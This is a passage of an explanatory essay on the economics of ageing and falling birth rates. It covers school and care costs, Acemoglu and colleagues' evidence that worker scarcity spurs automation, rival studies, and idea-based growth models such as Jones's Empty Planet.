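School districts that lose pupils can't cut spending in proportion. In Kearney and Pardue's volume, the economist Jeffrey Clemens estimates from data on public school districts that spending per pupil increases four times as much when enrolment falls by 10 per cent as it decreases when enrolment rises by 10 per cent. A district can fill empty seats cheaply, but closing a school is slow and unpopular.

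Suppose a district with 1,000 pupils spends $12,000 on each, and 100 more pupils would cut spending per pupil by 1 per cent. On Clemens's estimate, 100 fewer pupils would raise it by 4 per cent, to $12,480. Total spending would then fall by only about 6 per cent when enrolment fell by 10 per cent. Clemens calls his evidence preliminary, but if it holds up, a cost per pupil measured while enrolment was growing will be too low for the decades when enrolment shrinks. About half of American counties lost population between 2010 and 2020, and they also have to fund pensions and health plans for their retired employees.

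### Care

Older people also need help with daily life, and this takes people's time as well as money. If every ten people over 65 need one full-time carer, paid or unpaid, the eurozone's ageing would raise the share of working-age people needed for care from 3.5 to 5.7 per cent by 2050. Some of these carers could come from schools and nurseries that have fewer children to look after.

Economic growth helps less with the cost of care than with pensions. If output per worker doubles, the same tax rate pays for pensions twice as large. But helping someone wash and dress still takes as long as before, and carers will take other jobs unless their wages rise with everyone else's. So a projection that holds the cost of care per person fixed while wages grow will underestimate spending on care.

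Low fertility also leaves older people with fewer relatives to help them. A married couple who are both only children may have four parents to look after, with no siblings to share the work. Some people will have no children to rely on, including more than a quarter of Japanese women born in 1979, who will turn 80 in 2059.

The cost per patient may matter more to public budgets than the number of births. According to Brown Political Review, a fertility rate 0.1 higher would cut the 75-year deficit of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, by $425 billion, while health costs growing 1 per cent faster than expected would add $16 trillion. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because 0.1 is a small change in fertility, but even a rise of 0.5, from 1.6 to 2.1, would save only about $2 trillion if the effect grows in proportion.

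### The age at which people count as old

These calculations mostly count people as old from 65, but a 65-year-old today can expect to live longer than one in 1970 could. David Bloom and Rainer Kotschy, whose 2023 work Weil discusses, compare a fixed age with a threshold that moves with life expectancy. One simple version sets the threshold at the age when people have an average of 15 years left to live. In the United States, that age rose by seven years between 1970 and 2020.

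The table shows how much the choice matters in an invented population where everyone starts work at 20 and dies at exactly 80 or exactly 87, and where the fertility rate has been constant for a long time. It gives the old-age dependency ratio, the number of old people per 100 people of working age.

| | Old from age 65 | Old for the last 15 years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of 80 years, replacement fertility | 33 | 33 |
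| Lives of 87 years, replacement fertility | 49 | 29 |
| Lives of 80 years, fertility 1.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Lives of 87 years, fertility 1.5 | 71 | 41 |

Seven more years of life sharply raise the ratio of old people to workers if the threshold for old age is fixed at 65, but lower it if the threshold moves, because all the extra years then count as working years. Low fertility raises the ratio under both definitions. When people live to 87, it adds 22 old people per 100 workers under the fixed threshold and 12 under the moving one. If young people also stayed in education for two more years, the last figure in the table would rise from 41 to 43.

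The right threshold for old age depends on what the modeller wants to estimate. Pension spending follows the legal pension age, which moves only when governments change it. The need for care depends more on health and the number of years people have left. Employment depends on whether people can and want to keep working, and someone with 15 years left to live may be unable to do heavy manual work.

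Longer careers also affect younger workers. In another chapter of Kearney and Pardue's volume, Nicola Bianchi and Matteo Paradisi find that older American workers hold a growing share of the best jobs. In the mid-1970s, people over 50 were about 5 percentage points more likely than people under 30 to hold a management job in the top quarter of wages. By 2024 the gap was almost 8.3 points. Firms gain from older workers' experience, at least for a while, but younger workers wait longer for promotion, which can delay buying a home or starting a family.

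## How technology responds when workers become scarce

Most calculations of the cost of ageing assume that ageing doesn't affect the pace of technical progress. But the supply of workers affects which machines firms develop and buy. A warehouse that can't fill its shifts may buy sorting robots, and a robot maker that expects more such orders will spend more on research. If this happens across a whole economy, output falls by less than the loss of workers alone would suggest, and may not fall at all.

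In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to the British economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that scarce and expensive inputs steer invention. Later historians used it to explain why nineteenth-century American firms adopted labour-saving machinery faster than British ones, and why Britain, where wages were high, industrialised first.

Good recent evidence supports the first half of the argument, that a shortage of workers leads firms to mechanise. American farms adopted more machinery after the government stopped admitting Mexican seasonal workers. French regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later produced more patents for labour-saving technology. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in 2022 that ageing countries and ageing American regions adopted industrial robots faster, especially in industries that employ many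 young and middle-aged people.

A shortage of workers can also discourage invention. A robot that lays bricks is worth more when bricklayers are hard to find, but a better trowel is worth less, because fewer people will use it. The effect on invention therefore depends on whether new technology mostly replaces workers or mostly helps them.

### A formula for the response

If employers compete for workers, pay roughly equals what a worker adds to output. So if young workers earn 40 per cent of all income, 1 per cent fewer of them lowers output by 0.4 per cent while machines and methods stay the same. In standard growth models such as Solow's, technology doesn't respond to scarcity, and the loss then grows as capital shrinks too. Acemoglu and colleagues let firms choose how much to automate and get

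effect of young labour on output = s_L × (1 − ε_Lθ ÷ ε_θθ)

The result is an elasticity, the percentage change in output when the number of young workers rises by 1 per cent. The first term, s_L, is young workers' share of income, and θ is the level of automation. When automation rises by 1 per cent, an extra young worker's contribution falls by ε_Lθ per cent and the contribution of further automation falls by ε_θθ per cent.

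When young workers become scarce, automating their work becomes more profitable, and ε_Lθ measures how much more. Firms then automate until the extra profit is gone, which takes less automation if ε_θθ is large. The additional automation raises output because developers of new technology receive only part of its benefits, and so normally develop too little of it.

With an income share of 0.4, the formula gives these results:

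| ε_Lθ ÷ ε_θθ | Effect of 1% more young workers on output | Effect of 10% fewer young workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | about −4% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | about −2% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.2% | about +2% |

A ratio of zero is the case where technology doesn't respond. Above one, a country with fewer young workers produces more in total.

A simple model of automation in the paper's appendix shows how a shortage of young workers could raise output. Either a machine or a young worker does each task. Suppose there are 100 tasks, machines do half of them, and a task adds 1.5 units to output when a machine does it and 1 unit when people do it. Output is 125. Firms haven't automated the rest because each further step costs money to develop. If a tenth of the young workers disappear, each manual task has fewer people on it and gets done less well, so automation becomes more attractive. Firms automate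 five more tasks, after which each remaining manual task has as many workers as before. Output is now 55 × 1.5 + 45 = 127.5, or 2 per cent higher.

Part of that increase pays for the extra machines, and the rest goes to older workers, who manage production in this model. Young workers earn the same as before, because scarcity raises their pay and automation lowers it by the same amount. The example also assumes that firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant price. If the stock of machines were fixed, firms would have to spread it over more tasks, and output in this model could rise only if young workers earned less than about 9 per cent of all income.

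### Births in 1950 and incomes in 2020

Acemoglu and colleagues then tested whether countries with lower birth rates grew faster. For more than a hundred countries, they compared births per 100 people in 1950 with growth in GDP per working-age adult (aged 20 to 70) between 1970 and 2020. Babies born in 1950 reached working age around 1970. They adjusted for each country's income in 1970 and for its numbers of younger and older adults.

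They used past birth rates instead of workforce growth because migration and death rates respond to prosperity. A booming country attracts workers, so a simple comparison would make it look as if the workers had caused the boom. Births twenty years earlier can't respond to the boom unless parents anticipated it.

A birth rate one percentage point lower, such as 3 births per 100 people instead of 4, goes with 26.8 per cent higher GDP per working-age adult. (The study measures this in log points, so the exact percentage is about 31.) In a slightly different sample the figure is 23 per cent. By that estimate, the 1.6-point gap in birth rates between the United States and Mexico in 1950 accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in their growth over the next fifty years.

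Total GDP hardly differs between countries with high and low birth rates. The estimated coefficient is −0.006, so a birth rate one point lower goes with total GDP 0.6 per cent higher. Seventy years after birth rates diverge by one point, the country with the lower birth rate has a working-age population about 25 log points smaller. If total output is the same in both countries, that country must produce about 25 log points more per working-age adult.

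But the estimate for total GDP is very uncertain. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is 0.130, so the 95 per cent range runs from a fall in total GDP of about 22 per cent to a rise of about 30 per cent. The bottom of that range matches a simple model with fixed technology, in which output eventually falls in full proportion to the workforce. At the top, having fewer workers raises total output. If labour's share of income is 0.6, the ratio in the formula could be anywhere from below zero to more than two.

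The paper's more precise estimate splits the half-century into two 25-year periods. A birth rate one point lower is associated with 13 per cent higher total GDP (standard error 6 points), or 7 per cent higher (standard error 7 points) when the comparison is within continents. These figures make a large loss of GDP within 25 years unlikely.

#### Whether something else explains the pattern

Countries that had low birth rates in 1950 differed from the others in many ways. The economics blogger Noah Smith objects that the estimate weakens as the study adjusts for more of these differences. Adjusting for education, urbanisation and continent together reduces it from 23 per cent to 4 per cent, with a standard error of 12. The estimate remains larger in the version with two shorter periods, at 11 per cent with a standard error of 6. Smith suspects that differences the study did not adjust for,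 such as the quality of political institutions, could explain the rest.

After the basic adjustments, countries with low and high birth rates grew at similar speeds until the smaller generations reached working age. The gap then widened to 22 per cent after twenty years and 29 per cent after forty. This timing partly answers the objection that a lasting advantage, such as better courts, explains the gap, because such an advantage should have shown up earlier too.

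The American evidence is more precise. Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the exercise for 722 commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work. A birth rate one point lower in 1950 was associated with wages 7.6 per cent higher by 2020 (standard error 1.6), holding constant the mix of workers by age, sex, race and education. Total earnings were no lower. The effect is smaller than between countries. They think this is because local differences in birth rates fade faster, so the workforce shrinks by less than half as much.

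Smith explains the American result differently. Cities such as Boston and San Francisco had few births in 1940 and later attracted talented people and high-technology industries from the rest of the country. Other research shows that this sorting strengthened after 1970, just as people born in the 1950s were starting work, so the timing doesn't help separate the two explanations. Adjusting wages for education removes only some of the effect of sorting, because a gifted engineer and an average one can hold the same degree. A company in Boston can also sell its robots to a factory in Indiana, which makes it hard to tell which area's births affected which area's technology.

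The measure of success also matters, because ageing has made growth per person and growth per working-age adult quite different, according to the Hoover Institution's summary of a paper by Fernández-Villaverde and two co-authors. But if total GDP is unchanged, a smaller population is also richer per person, so the objection to the measure adds little to the doubt about total GDP.

### Patents and productivity

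If technology responds to a scarcity of workers, the response should be visible in patents. Acemoglu and colleagues studied three groups of American patents, counting how often later patents cite each one. They identified automation patents by comparing patent texts with descriptions of the work done in different occupations. The table gives the estimated increase in each group's share of new patents when the birth rate is one point lower, with standard errors in brackets.

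| Share of new patents (percentage points) | Across countries | Across US commuting zones |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication technology | 10 (4) | 14 (5) |
| Automation | 7 (9) | 7 (5) |
| Industries that rely heavily on labour | 11 (7) | 7 (6) |

All six estimates have the same sign, but only those for information technology are clearly different from zero. These are weaker evidence for the theory, because many computing patents have nothing to do with replacing workers. The estimates for automation, which the theory is about, could easily be zero. Patents are also a rough measure of how firms respond to a shortage of workers, since a firm may buy a machine invented in another country.

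Low birth rates are also associated with a shift towards high-technology exports and, within the United States, towards jobs in research-intensive industries.

Total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital don't account for, is about 15 per cent higher after thirty years when the birth rate is one point lower. An estimated 9.6 per cent would be enough to make up for the missing workers. But this isn't independent evidence that technology improved. Productivity is calculated from output, so if a country's workforce shrinks and its output doesn't, its measured productivity rises, whether the cause is better technology, better management or more overtime. Data on sixty American industries could have provided a separate check, but the estimates are too noisy to be useful.

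Acemoglu's earlier finding that robots lowered American wages can be true alongside this one, although Smith sees a contradiction. An industrial robot bought where workers are plentiful takes over tasks and leaves more people competing for the rest, while one bought to fill a labor shortage mostly does work that no one was available to do. In the 100-task example, automation that only makes up for scarcity does not change young workers' pay.

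### Other reasons that fewer births might raise output

The paper tests three rival explanations. One is that women with fewer children take more paid work. In the 38 countries with suitable data, however, female employment rose more where birth rates were higher.

Another possible explanation is that parents and schools invest more in each child, as in Becker's theory. According to WU Vienna's account of research by the economist Klaus Prettner and colleagues, these children also tend to be healthier. Acemoglu and colleagues find little sign of this. Across countries, years of schooling rose less where birth rates were low. Across commuting zones, the share of young adults with degrees is about 2 percentage points higher where the birth rate is one point lower. Graduates earn about 75 per cent more than others, so this accounts for a wage increase of only 1.5 per cent (0.02 × 75), while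 wages rose by more than 10 per cent. The test counts only years of schooling and degrees, so it would miss improvements in children's learning or health.

The third possibility is that low birth rates speed up the move from farming to manufacturing. The results are weak across countries, and within the United States they are the opposite of what this predicts.

### Soldiers and civilians

Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older. Acemoglu and colleagues used deaths in the Second World War to separate the two effects. Civilian deaths were spread over all ages and mainly reduced the size of the population, while military deaths fell mostly on young men and so also made young workers scarce.

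Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1 per cent of the pre-war population are associated with 9.1 per cent higher GDP per person in 1985. Civilian deaths on the same scale are associated with 3.6 per cent lower GDP per person, although the true difference could be zero. The authors conclude that the scarcity of young workers drives technology and that a smaller population by itself does not help.

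The size of the military effect is a reason for caution. Losing soldiers equal to 1 per cent of the population removes less than 2 per cent of working-age adults, yet it seems to raise income by 9 per cent. In the main results, a workforce about 22 per cent smaller goes with a gain of about 27 per cent. A missing soldier seems to raise income several times as much as a missing birth, which is hard to believe. Countries that lost many soldiers, such as Germany, also rebuilt their industries with modern equipment after the war and grew fast for that reason. The comparison adjusts for income in 1935 but not for wartime destruction. The estimate halves, to 4.5 per cent, in the 18 countries with data on age.

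### Studies that find ageing slows growth

By contrast, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell (2023) compared American states and found that a 10 per cent rise in the share of people over 60 lowers GDP per person by about 5.5 per cent over a decade. Because migration towards prosperous states changes the age mix, they predicted each state's ageing from its earlier age structure.

Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result exactly and then changed two of the original study's choices. That study adjusts for each state's mix of industries in each period, and it includes Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC.

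| Version | Effect on GDP per person of a 10% rise in the share over 60 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −5.5% | 1.7 |
| Without adjusting for industries | −0.3% | 2.5 |
| Without Alaska, Hawaii and DC | −3.5% | 2.5 |
| Without either | +0.9% | 2.9 |

Their reply shows that the finding is fragile, but not that it is wrong. Dropping three small places leaves an effect well within the original study's margin of error. Adjusting for industries is also reasonable, because a slump in steel hurts Pennsylvania more than Florida, whatever the age of each state's people. But the same adjustment weakens their own American result, cutting the wage gain from a lower birth rate from 11 to 7 per cent, and from 9 to 2 per cent in the strictest version.

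Fumio Hayashi (2025) studied 52 countries that had completed the shift to low birth and death rates by 1990. Where the ratio of older to younger people was 10 per cent higher, income grew about 0.35 percentage points a year more slowly over the next thirty years. Acemoglu and colleagues object that Hayashi compares income growth with the level of ageing. When they compare income growth with the change in ageing instead, the effect disappears.

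The right comparison depends on what young people contribute. If they mainly supply labour, an older workforce changes how much a country produces, and growth slows only while the workforce is ageing. Hayashi argues that young people also do much of the research, so a country with few of them improves its technology more slowly every year, even after ageing has stopped. Acemoglu and colleagues respond that young workers mostly do manual tasks that machines can take over. Both could be true in the same country, and researchers can't settle the question from the statistics without a better measure of who produces new ideas.

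Smith also cites a study by Yunus Aksoy and colleagues, which found that low fertility and slow population growth were associated with slower economic growth in OECD countries from 1970 to 2014. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that such studies cover shorter periods and don't focus on birth rates. The length of the period matters because, over ten years, an ageing population mostly means more retirements, and firms may need longer than that to develop and install new machines.

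### Smaller markets

Smith's broader objection is that people buy things as well as make them. A firm develops a new machine because it expects to sell what the machine produces, and with fewer people there are fewer customers. He mentions that an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that larger markets lead to more new medicines. Smith suggests that immigration usually has little effect on wages for the same reason, since immigrants add to the demand for labour as well as the supply.

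If total GDP doesn't fall, the market doesn't shrink, because there are fewer customers but each spends more. A single country can also sell abroad. South Korea's carmakers could respond to a shortage of Korean workers by using more robots and still find buyers in countries with growing populations.

That option disappears if birth rates fall everywhere, and the comparison between countries can't measure what happens then, because it shows only how countries with low birth rates did relative to countries with high ones over the same years. If falling births worldwide slowed growth by half a percentage point a year in every country, because markets grew more slowly or fewer people were inventing things, the estimate would be the same. The result is good evidence on whether one country falls behind others by having fewer children, but much weaker evidence on what happens when every country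 has fewer.

### From growing to shrinking populations

The world had 3.78 births per 100 people in 1950 and 1.71 in 2025. China now has 0.63, Japan 0.60 and South Korea 0.46. For most of the period the study covers, a lower birth rate made the workforce grow more slowly but did not shrink it.

In the main estimate, a one-point fall in the birth rate has the same effect whatever the starting level. This can't hold at today's lowest rates, since South Korea's is already below 1 birth per 100 people. A fall from 1.0 to 0.5 births per 100 people is only half a point, but if it lasted seventy years it would roughly halve the working-age population. Output per worker would have to double to keep total output the same. The main estimate, a 23 per cent gain in output per worker for a one-point difference, implies a gain of only about 12 per cent, which would leave total output about 44 per cent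 lower. A version based on proportional changes in birth rates implies a gain of about 40 per cent, which would leave total output about 29 per cent lower. So the past result of no loss in total output doesn't carry over to very low birth rates, even if the estimates behind it are correct.

China will be the largest test of whether technology can make up for a shrinking workforce. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own centre, says China's working-age population will fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100. To make up for the whole loss, labour-saving technology would have to more than triple output per worker. Over 75 years, that is about 1.6 per cent a year on top of the growth that would have happened anyway.

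Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, makes the same point with fertility rates. A statistical comparison counts both 1.56 and 0.75 children per woman as low fertility, although the population shrinks far faster at 0.75. On the Works in Progress podcast, he says that low fertility is harmful mainly when it is very low, and that it also has some benefits.

Some evidence suggests the effect persists at lower birth rates. When Acemoglu and colleagues limited the sample to countries that had completed the demographic transition by 1990, the gain in GDP per worker was still 21 per cent, with a standard error of 10. But the relevant births were in 1950 and 1975, when most of these countries still had growing populations.

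The authors say it isn't established whether their findings are a guide to the future. In *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum*, a set of reactions collected by Science Media Center Germany, the outside experts Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig (2026) also doubt that the historical analysis applies to current demographic change. They differ on how convincing the analysis is, but accept that it shows low birth rates needn't cause economic losses. Prettner, who rates the methods very highly, adds that earlier studies had already found other ways economies adjust, including higher employment and more investment in infrastructure.

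The speed of ageing is also new. The IMF expects the share of people aged 65 and over in countries with shrinking populations to rise from 17.3 per cent in 2025 to 30.9 per cent in 2050. Firms had decades to adapt to the end of the baby boom. They will have less time to adapt this time, but they will have better machines, including AI that can do some office work.

Poorer countries may find it harder to respond. Yamada (2026), in *Sustainability Challenges of Entering Population Decline at Low Income Levels*, notes that fertility in low- and middle-income countries is falling at an earlier stage of development than it did in countries whose fertility fell before theirs. A firm in a country with low wages and expensive credit gains little by replacing workers with machines, even when its workforce has stopped growing. In the formula, the ratio for such a country could be close to zero while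 Japan's is close to one.

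## How population size affects the growth of ideas

Acemoglu and colleagues compared countries and regions, so their findings can't show what happens to invention when the whole world has fewer people. Economists study that question with models of how people produce ideas.

### How ideas differ from machines

A firm must buy a million computers to equip a million workers, but someone needs to write their spreadsheet program only once. Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for working out what this implies for growth. A firm can double a factory's output by building a second factory with the same number of workers and machines, using the same blueprint. If the blueprint also improves, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per person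 and on the total number of ideas, rather than ideas per person.

If the same share of people do research, a larger population finds more ideas, and each idea can raise everyone's income. The population that matters is the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas, so large countries aren't necessarily richer. Jones (2022) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that Luxembourg doesn't grow only because of ideas from Luxembourg.

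Growth also depends on whether ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. A simple formula allows for this:

growth rate of ideas = α × population ÷ A^β

Here A is the stock of ideas, α measures how productive researchers are and what share of people do research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a constant population raises productivity by the same percentage every year, forever. Estimates of β are about 0.2 for computer chips, 3 for the whole American economy, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

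With β = 3, ideas can keep growing by 1 per cent a year only if the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year. The share of people who do research can't rise forever, so in the long run the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, ideas can then grow by only a third of a per cent a year.

American income per person has grown by 2 per cent a year since 1950, and Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth. A rising share of people working in research added 0.7 points, more schooling 0.5, better use of people's talents 0.3, and more women in paid work 0.2. He thinks growth from the last four sources must eventually end. If he is right, growth will slow even if births don't fall, so a scenario should not attribute the whole slowdown to low fertility.

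### Ideas in a shrinking population

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones first assumes that population N falls at a fixed rate η:

dA/dt = αN·A^(1−β), with N = N₀·e^(−ηt)

Moving every A to the left-hand side gives

A^(β−1) dA = αN₀·e^(−ηt) dt

and adding up both sides from today (time 0) to time t gives

(A^β − A₀^β) ÷ β = (αN₀ ÷ η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

Today's growth rate of ideas is g = αN₀ ÷ A₀^β. Multiplying by β and dividing by A₀^β therefore turns the equation into

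(A ÷ A₀)^β = 1 + (βg ÷ η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

As time passes, e^(−ηt) shrinks to nothing, so the stock of ideas can rise in total only by the factor

(1 + βg ÷ η)^(1/β)

With β = 3 and g = η = 1 per cent, the factor is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. Income per person is proportional to ideas in this version of the model, so it levels off at 59 per cent above today's while the population vanishes. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. With a second set of estimates, which allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, the final gain is about 91 per cent.

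The gain is limited because the amount of research still to come is limited. From now on, a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year will live as many years of life in total as today's population would live in a century at constant size. A constant population therefore reaches the same 59 per cent gain after 100 years and exceeds it after that. The table shows income per person in the model, with today's level set at 100.

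| Years from now | Population falls 1% a year | Constant population | Population grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 130 | 136 | 143 |
| 100 | 143 | 159 | 183 |
| 200 | 153 | 191 | 272 |
| 300 | 157 | 215 | 388 |
| Eventual limit | 159 | none | none |

After 50 years, the shrinking population is only about 4 per cent poorer than the constant one. Half of the shrinking population's eventual gain arrives within 49 years. Jones gives 85 to 133 years, but those figures match a decline of 0.5 per cent a year, not the 1 per cent he states.

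The limit also depends on the fertility rate. The next table applies the simple rule to 30-year generations and again assumes that ideas grow by 1 per cent a year today.

| Constant fertility rate | Population decline per year | Final gain in income if β = 3 | Final gain if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 90% | 600% |
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 54% | 144% |
| 1.2 | 1.9% | 38% | 71% |

If ideas get harder to find, fertility matters less because each additional researcher adds less. Even if ideas don't get harder to find, growth eventually stops.

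Jones also leaves out the loss of knowledge. If people forgot ideas at a constant rate, a shrinking population would eventually become poorer. He mentions the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years. Modern methods of storing knowledge may prevent such losses, although a written manual is of little use if nobody has the skills to follow it.

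### When people choose how many children to have

So far, the rate of decline is exogenous. Jones then makes fertility endogenous by letting people divide their time between paid work and raising children:

population growth = 4.9% × share of time spent on children − death rate

The death rate is 1.1 per cent a year, which corresponds to an average life of 90 years. If people spend an eighth of their time on children, births are 0.6 per cent of the population a year, so the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year.

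In Jones's model, people want both consumption and descendants. They ignore the chance that their child will discover something useful to strangers, because the family gains almost nothing from that. In the main case, they keep spending an eighth of their time on children, however rich they become, so the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year forever. Letting people choose how many children to have therefore doesn't by itself change the forecast, which is the same as if the modeller had fixed that rate in advance.

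The forecast changes if society also counts the value of the ideas that extra people would find. Jones calculates the choices of a planner who takes these ideas into account and wants the best outcome for a family and its descendants. Under those choices, population and income both grow forever, an outcome he calls the Expanding Cosmos.

| | Empty Planet | Expanding Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on children | 12.5% | 46% |
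| Population | shrinks 0.5% a year | grows 1.16% a year |
| Income per person in the long run | stops growing | grows 0.43% a year |

A society could move from the first path to the second by subsidising children, for example, but Jones finds that it can wait too long to do so. In his calibration, doubling the population makes ideas grow about 68 per cent faster. That adds 0.7 percentage points if ideas are growing by 1 per cent a year, but only 0.07 points if they are growing by 0.1 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify the time spent raising so many children.

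During a long decline, the stock of ideas keeps rising while the number of people who could add to it falls, so ideas grow more slowly. Once they grow by less than about 0.1 per cent a year, the planner's best choice also leads to the Empty Planet. If ideas grow by 1 per cent a year today and the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent, the model reaches this point after about 240 years, when the population is 30 per cent of its present size. A delay of a few decades therefore wouldn't rule out the Expanding Cosmos.

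People caught in this trap could still have more children, but by Jones's measure of welfare they would no longer gain enough from doing so. He admits that economists don't agree on how to count people who exist in one future but not in another, and a planner who cared more about the number of lives might still choose growth. The result also depends on how much ideas matter. Under a common alternative assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the Expanding Cosmos disappears and decline is the best choice from the start.

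The Expanding Cosmos also requires the population to grow forever, which is physically impossible. Jones's model allows this because it doesn't include land or natural resources.

### More ideas or more resources per person

*The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2023) adds the missing resources. It compares worlds whose populations settle at different sizes instead of growing or shrinking forever. Fertility is at replacement level in each world, so the cost of raising children is the same per person and doesn't affect the comparison.

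A larger population has less land, timber and metal per person. It also has more ideas. Eden and Kuruc assume that people forget or stop using a small fraction of ideas each year, so the stock of ideas grows until new ones only replace those lost. That happens at a higher level in a larger population. The effect on income is

elasticity of income per person with respect to population = (r − e) ÷ (1 − k)

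where r is the percentage by which 1 per cent more people raises the stock of ideas in the long run, and e and k are the shares of income that go to owners of natural resources and of capital. The share e measures the loss from crowding, because 1 per cent more people with the same resources lowers output per person by e per cent. Dividing by 1 − k allows for the extra capital that people accumulate when they are more productive.

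Their estimates of r range from 0.2 to 0.5. One comes from a study of places that received more or fewer people after the Second World War for reasons close to chance. The resource share is between 0.02 and 0.08, so the gain from ideas exceeds the loss from sharing resources among more people in every case. The elasticity lies between 0.17 and 0.8, and is about 0.4 at central values of 0.3 for ideas, 0.03 for resources and 0.35 for capital. At that central value, a world that settled at 5 billion people would be about 25 per cent poorer per person than one that settled at 10 billion, and the full range is 11 to 43 per cent.

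The argument's weak point is that it applies today's resource share to the distant future. Eden and Kuruc note that the share has shown no trend for half a century, although the population doubled and the stock of machines and buildings grew even faster. If resources had become a bottleneck, their owners should have received more of the world's income. The share could still rise if supplies shrank and nothing could replace them, but it would have to be about ten times larger to reverse the result.

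Income shares also include only what somebody owns and charges for. In an extension, Eden and Kuruc include benefits of nature that everyone shares, and the result doesn't change. But they assume that people use nature at a sustainable rate whatever the size of the population. They call it an open question whether a larger population would find it easier or harder to agree to limit its use to that rate.

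### Income per year or per life

Kuruc (2024) later argued in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* that the usual conclusion from such models is misleading, because a larger population finds ideas sooner but its people also live sooner. Kuruc imagines that 20 billion people will live for 100 years each, and that a valuable invention takes a trillion years of human life to achieve. If 10 billion people live at a time, the invention arrives after 100 years, so the first 10 billion never have it and the other 10 billion always do. If all 20 billion live at once, it arrives after 50 years, and everyone has it for half of their life. In both cases, people live a trillion years in total without the invention and a trillion with it.

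The formula for a shrinking population also gives the nth person to live the same income as the nth person in a constant population. The shrinking population loses the later lives that a constant population would have had, which would have been richer still.

This is exactly true only if twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If researchers duplicate each other's work, a smaller population does better per life, because its researchers are spread over more years. If knowledge decays with time, a larger population does better, because more people can use an idea before it disappears. Kuruc knows of no strong evidence on whether duplication or the benefits of collaboration matter more at today's population size.

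His argument doesn't contradict Eden and Kuruc's finding, because they measure income in a given period. A government that wants to know how rich its citizens will be in 2100 needs income per person in that year, and by that measure more researchers help. Someone judging the whole of human history may prefer to average income over all lives, and then population size might hardly matter.

### Can research grow while the population shrinks?

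According to Jones's review, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two in every thousand people. Suppose a population of 8 billion, including 10 million researchers, shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The number of researchers could stay at 10 million for about 440 years if the share of people in research rose from one in 800 to one in ten. Over that period, ideas would grow as they do with a constant population, so the limit in the Empty Planet result would not take effect for centuries.

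Keeping ideas growing at 1 per cent a year is much harder. With β = 3, the number of researchers must grow by 3 per cent a year, so if the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, their share of it must grow by about 4 per cent a year. That share would reach one in ten after about 110 years. Research employment in the OECD countries grew by 4.1 per cent a year between 1981 and 2003, but by 2.8 per cent a year between 2003 and 2018. When China and Russia are included, growth slowed less, from 3.2 to 3.0 per cent a year.

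Countries that do little research today are the most obvious source of new researchers. Jones calculates that as China, India and other countries develop, the world could have three to seven times as many researchers, which would eventually make incomes 44 to 91 per cent higher than they would otherwise be. Women are another source, since they made up less than 12 per cent of American inventors in 2016. Removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. These are large gains, but each can happen only once. If the number of researchers tripled overnight and then fell by 1 per cent a year, the final gain in the first example would be 115 per cent instead of 59 per cent.

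Education can also make each researcher more productive. American schooling rose from about 4 years per person in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but has since levelled off. Jones argues that 20 years of education raises a person's productivity by a fixed amount, so education can't replace growth in the number of researchers forever. It could do so only if children learned in proportion to what their parents knew, so that doubling one generation's knowledge doubled what the next learned per hour. He finds almost no evidence for that.

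*Human capital-based growth with depopulation and class-size effects* (Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues, 2025) finds that slower population growth can raise or lower long-run income growth, depending on how much smaller classes improve learning. Smaller classes are a benefit of having fewer children, but classes can't keep shrinking forever.

In Kuruc's simple model, the number of customers doesn't affect the share of people who choose research, because a larger market raises the value of a patent and wages in other jobs by the same proportion. Population growth could still affect the share, because a patent earns money over many years. If the number of customers is falling, an inventor can expect lower sales in later years and has less reason to invest.

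Machines might also do research. Jones names artificial intelligence as one way that living standards could keep rising despite a declining population.

### Other models and uncertain estimates

Some models allow permanent growth without population growth. If β is zero, a constant population is enough, but growth still ends if the population shrinks. A later group of models assumes that researchers spread out over a growing range of products, so that growth depends on the number of researchers per product. If the range of products shrank along with the population, that number would hold steady and growth could continue. Jones objects that research gets harder even within a single product, such as a computer chip or a corn seed. In the model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), population growth drives long-run growth, but output can still outpace a declining population if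 research has a strong enough effect on productivity. This result doesn't show that such an outcome is likely.

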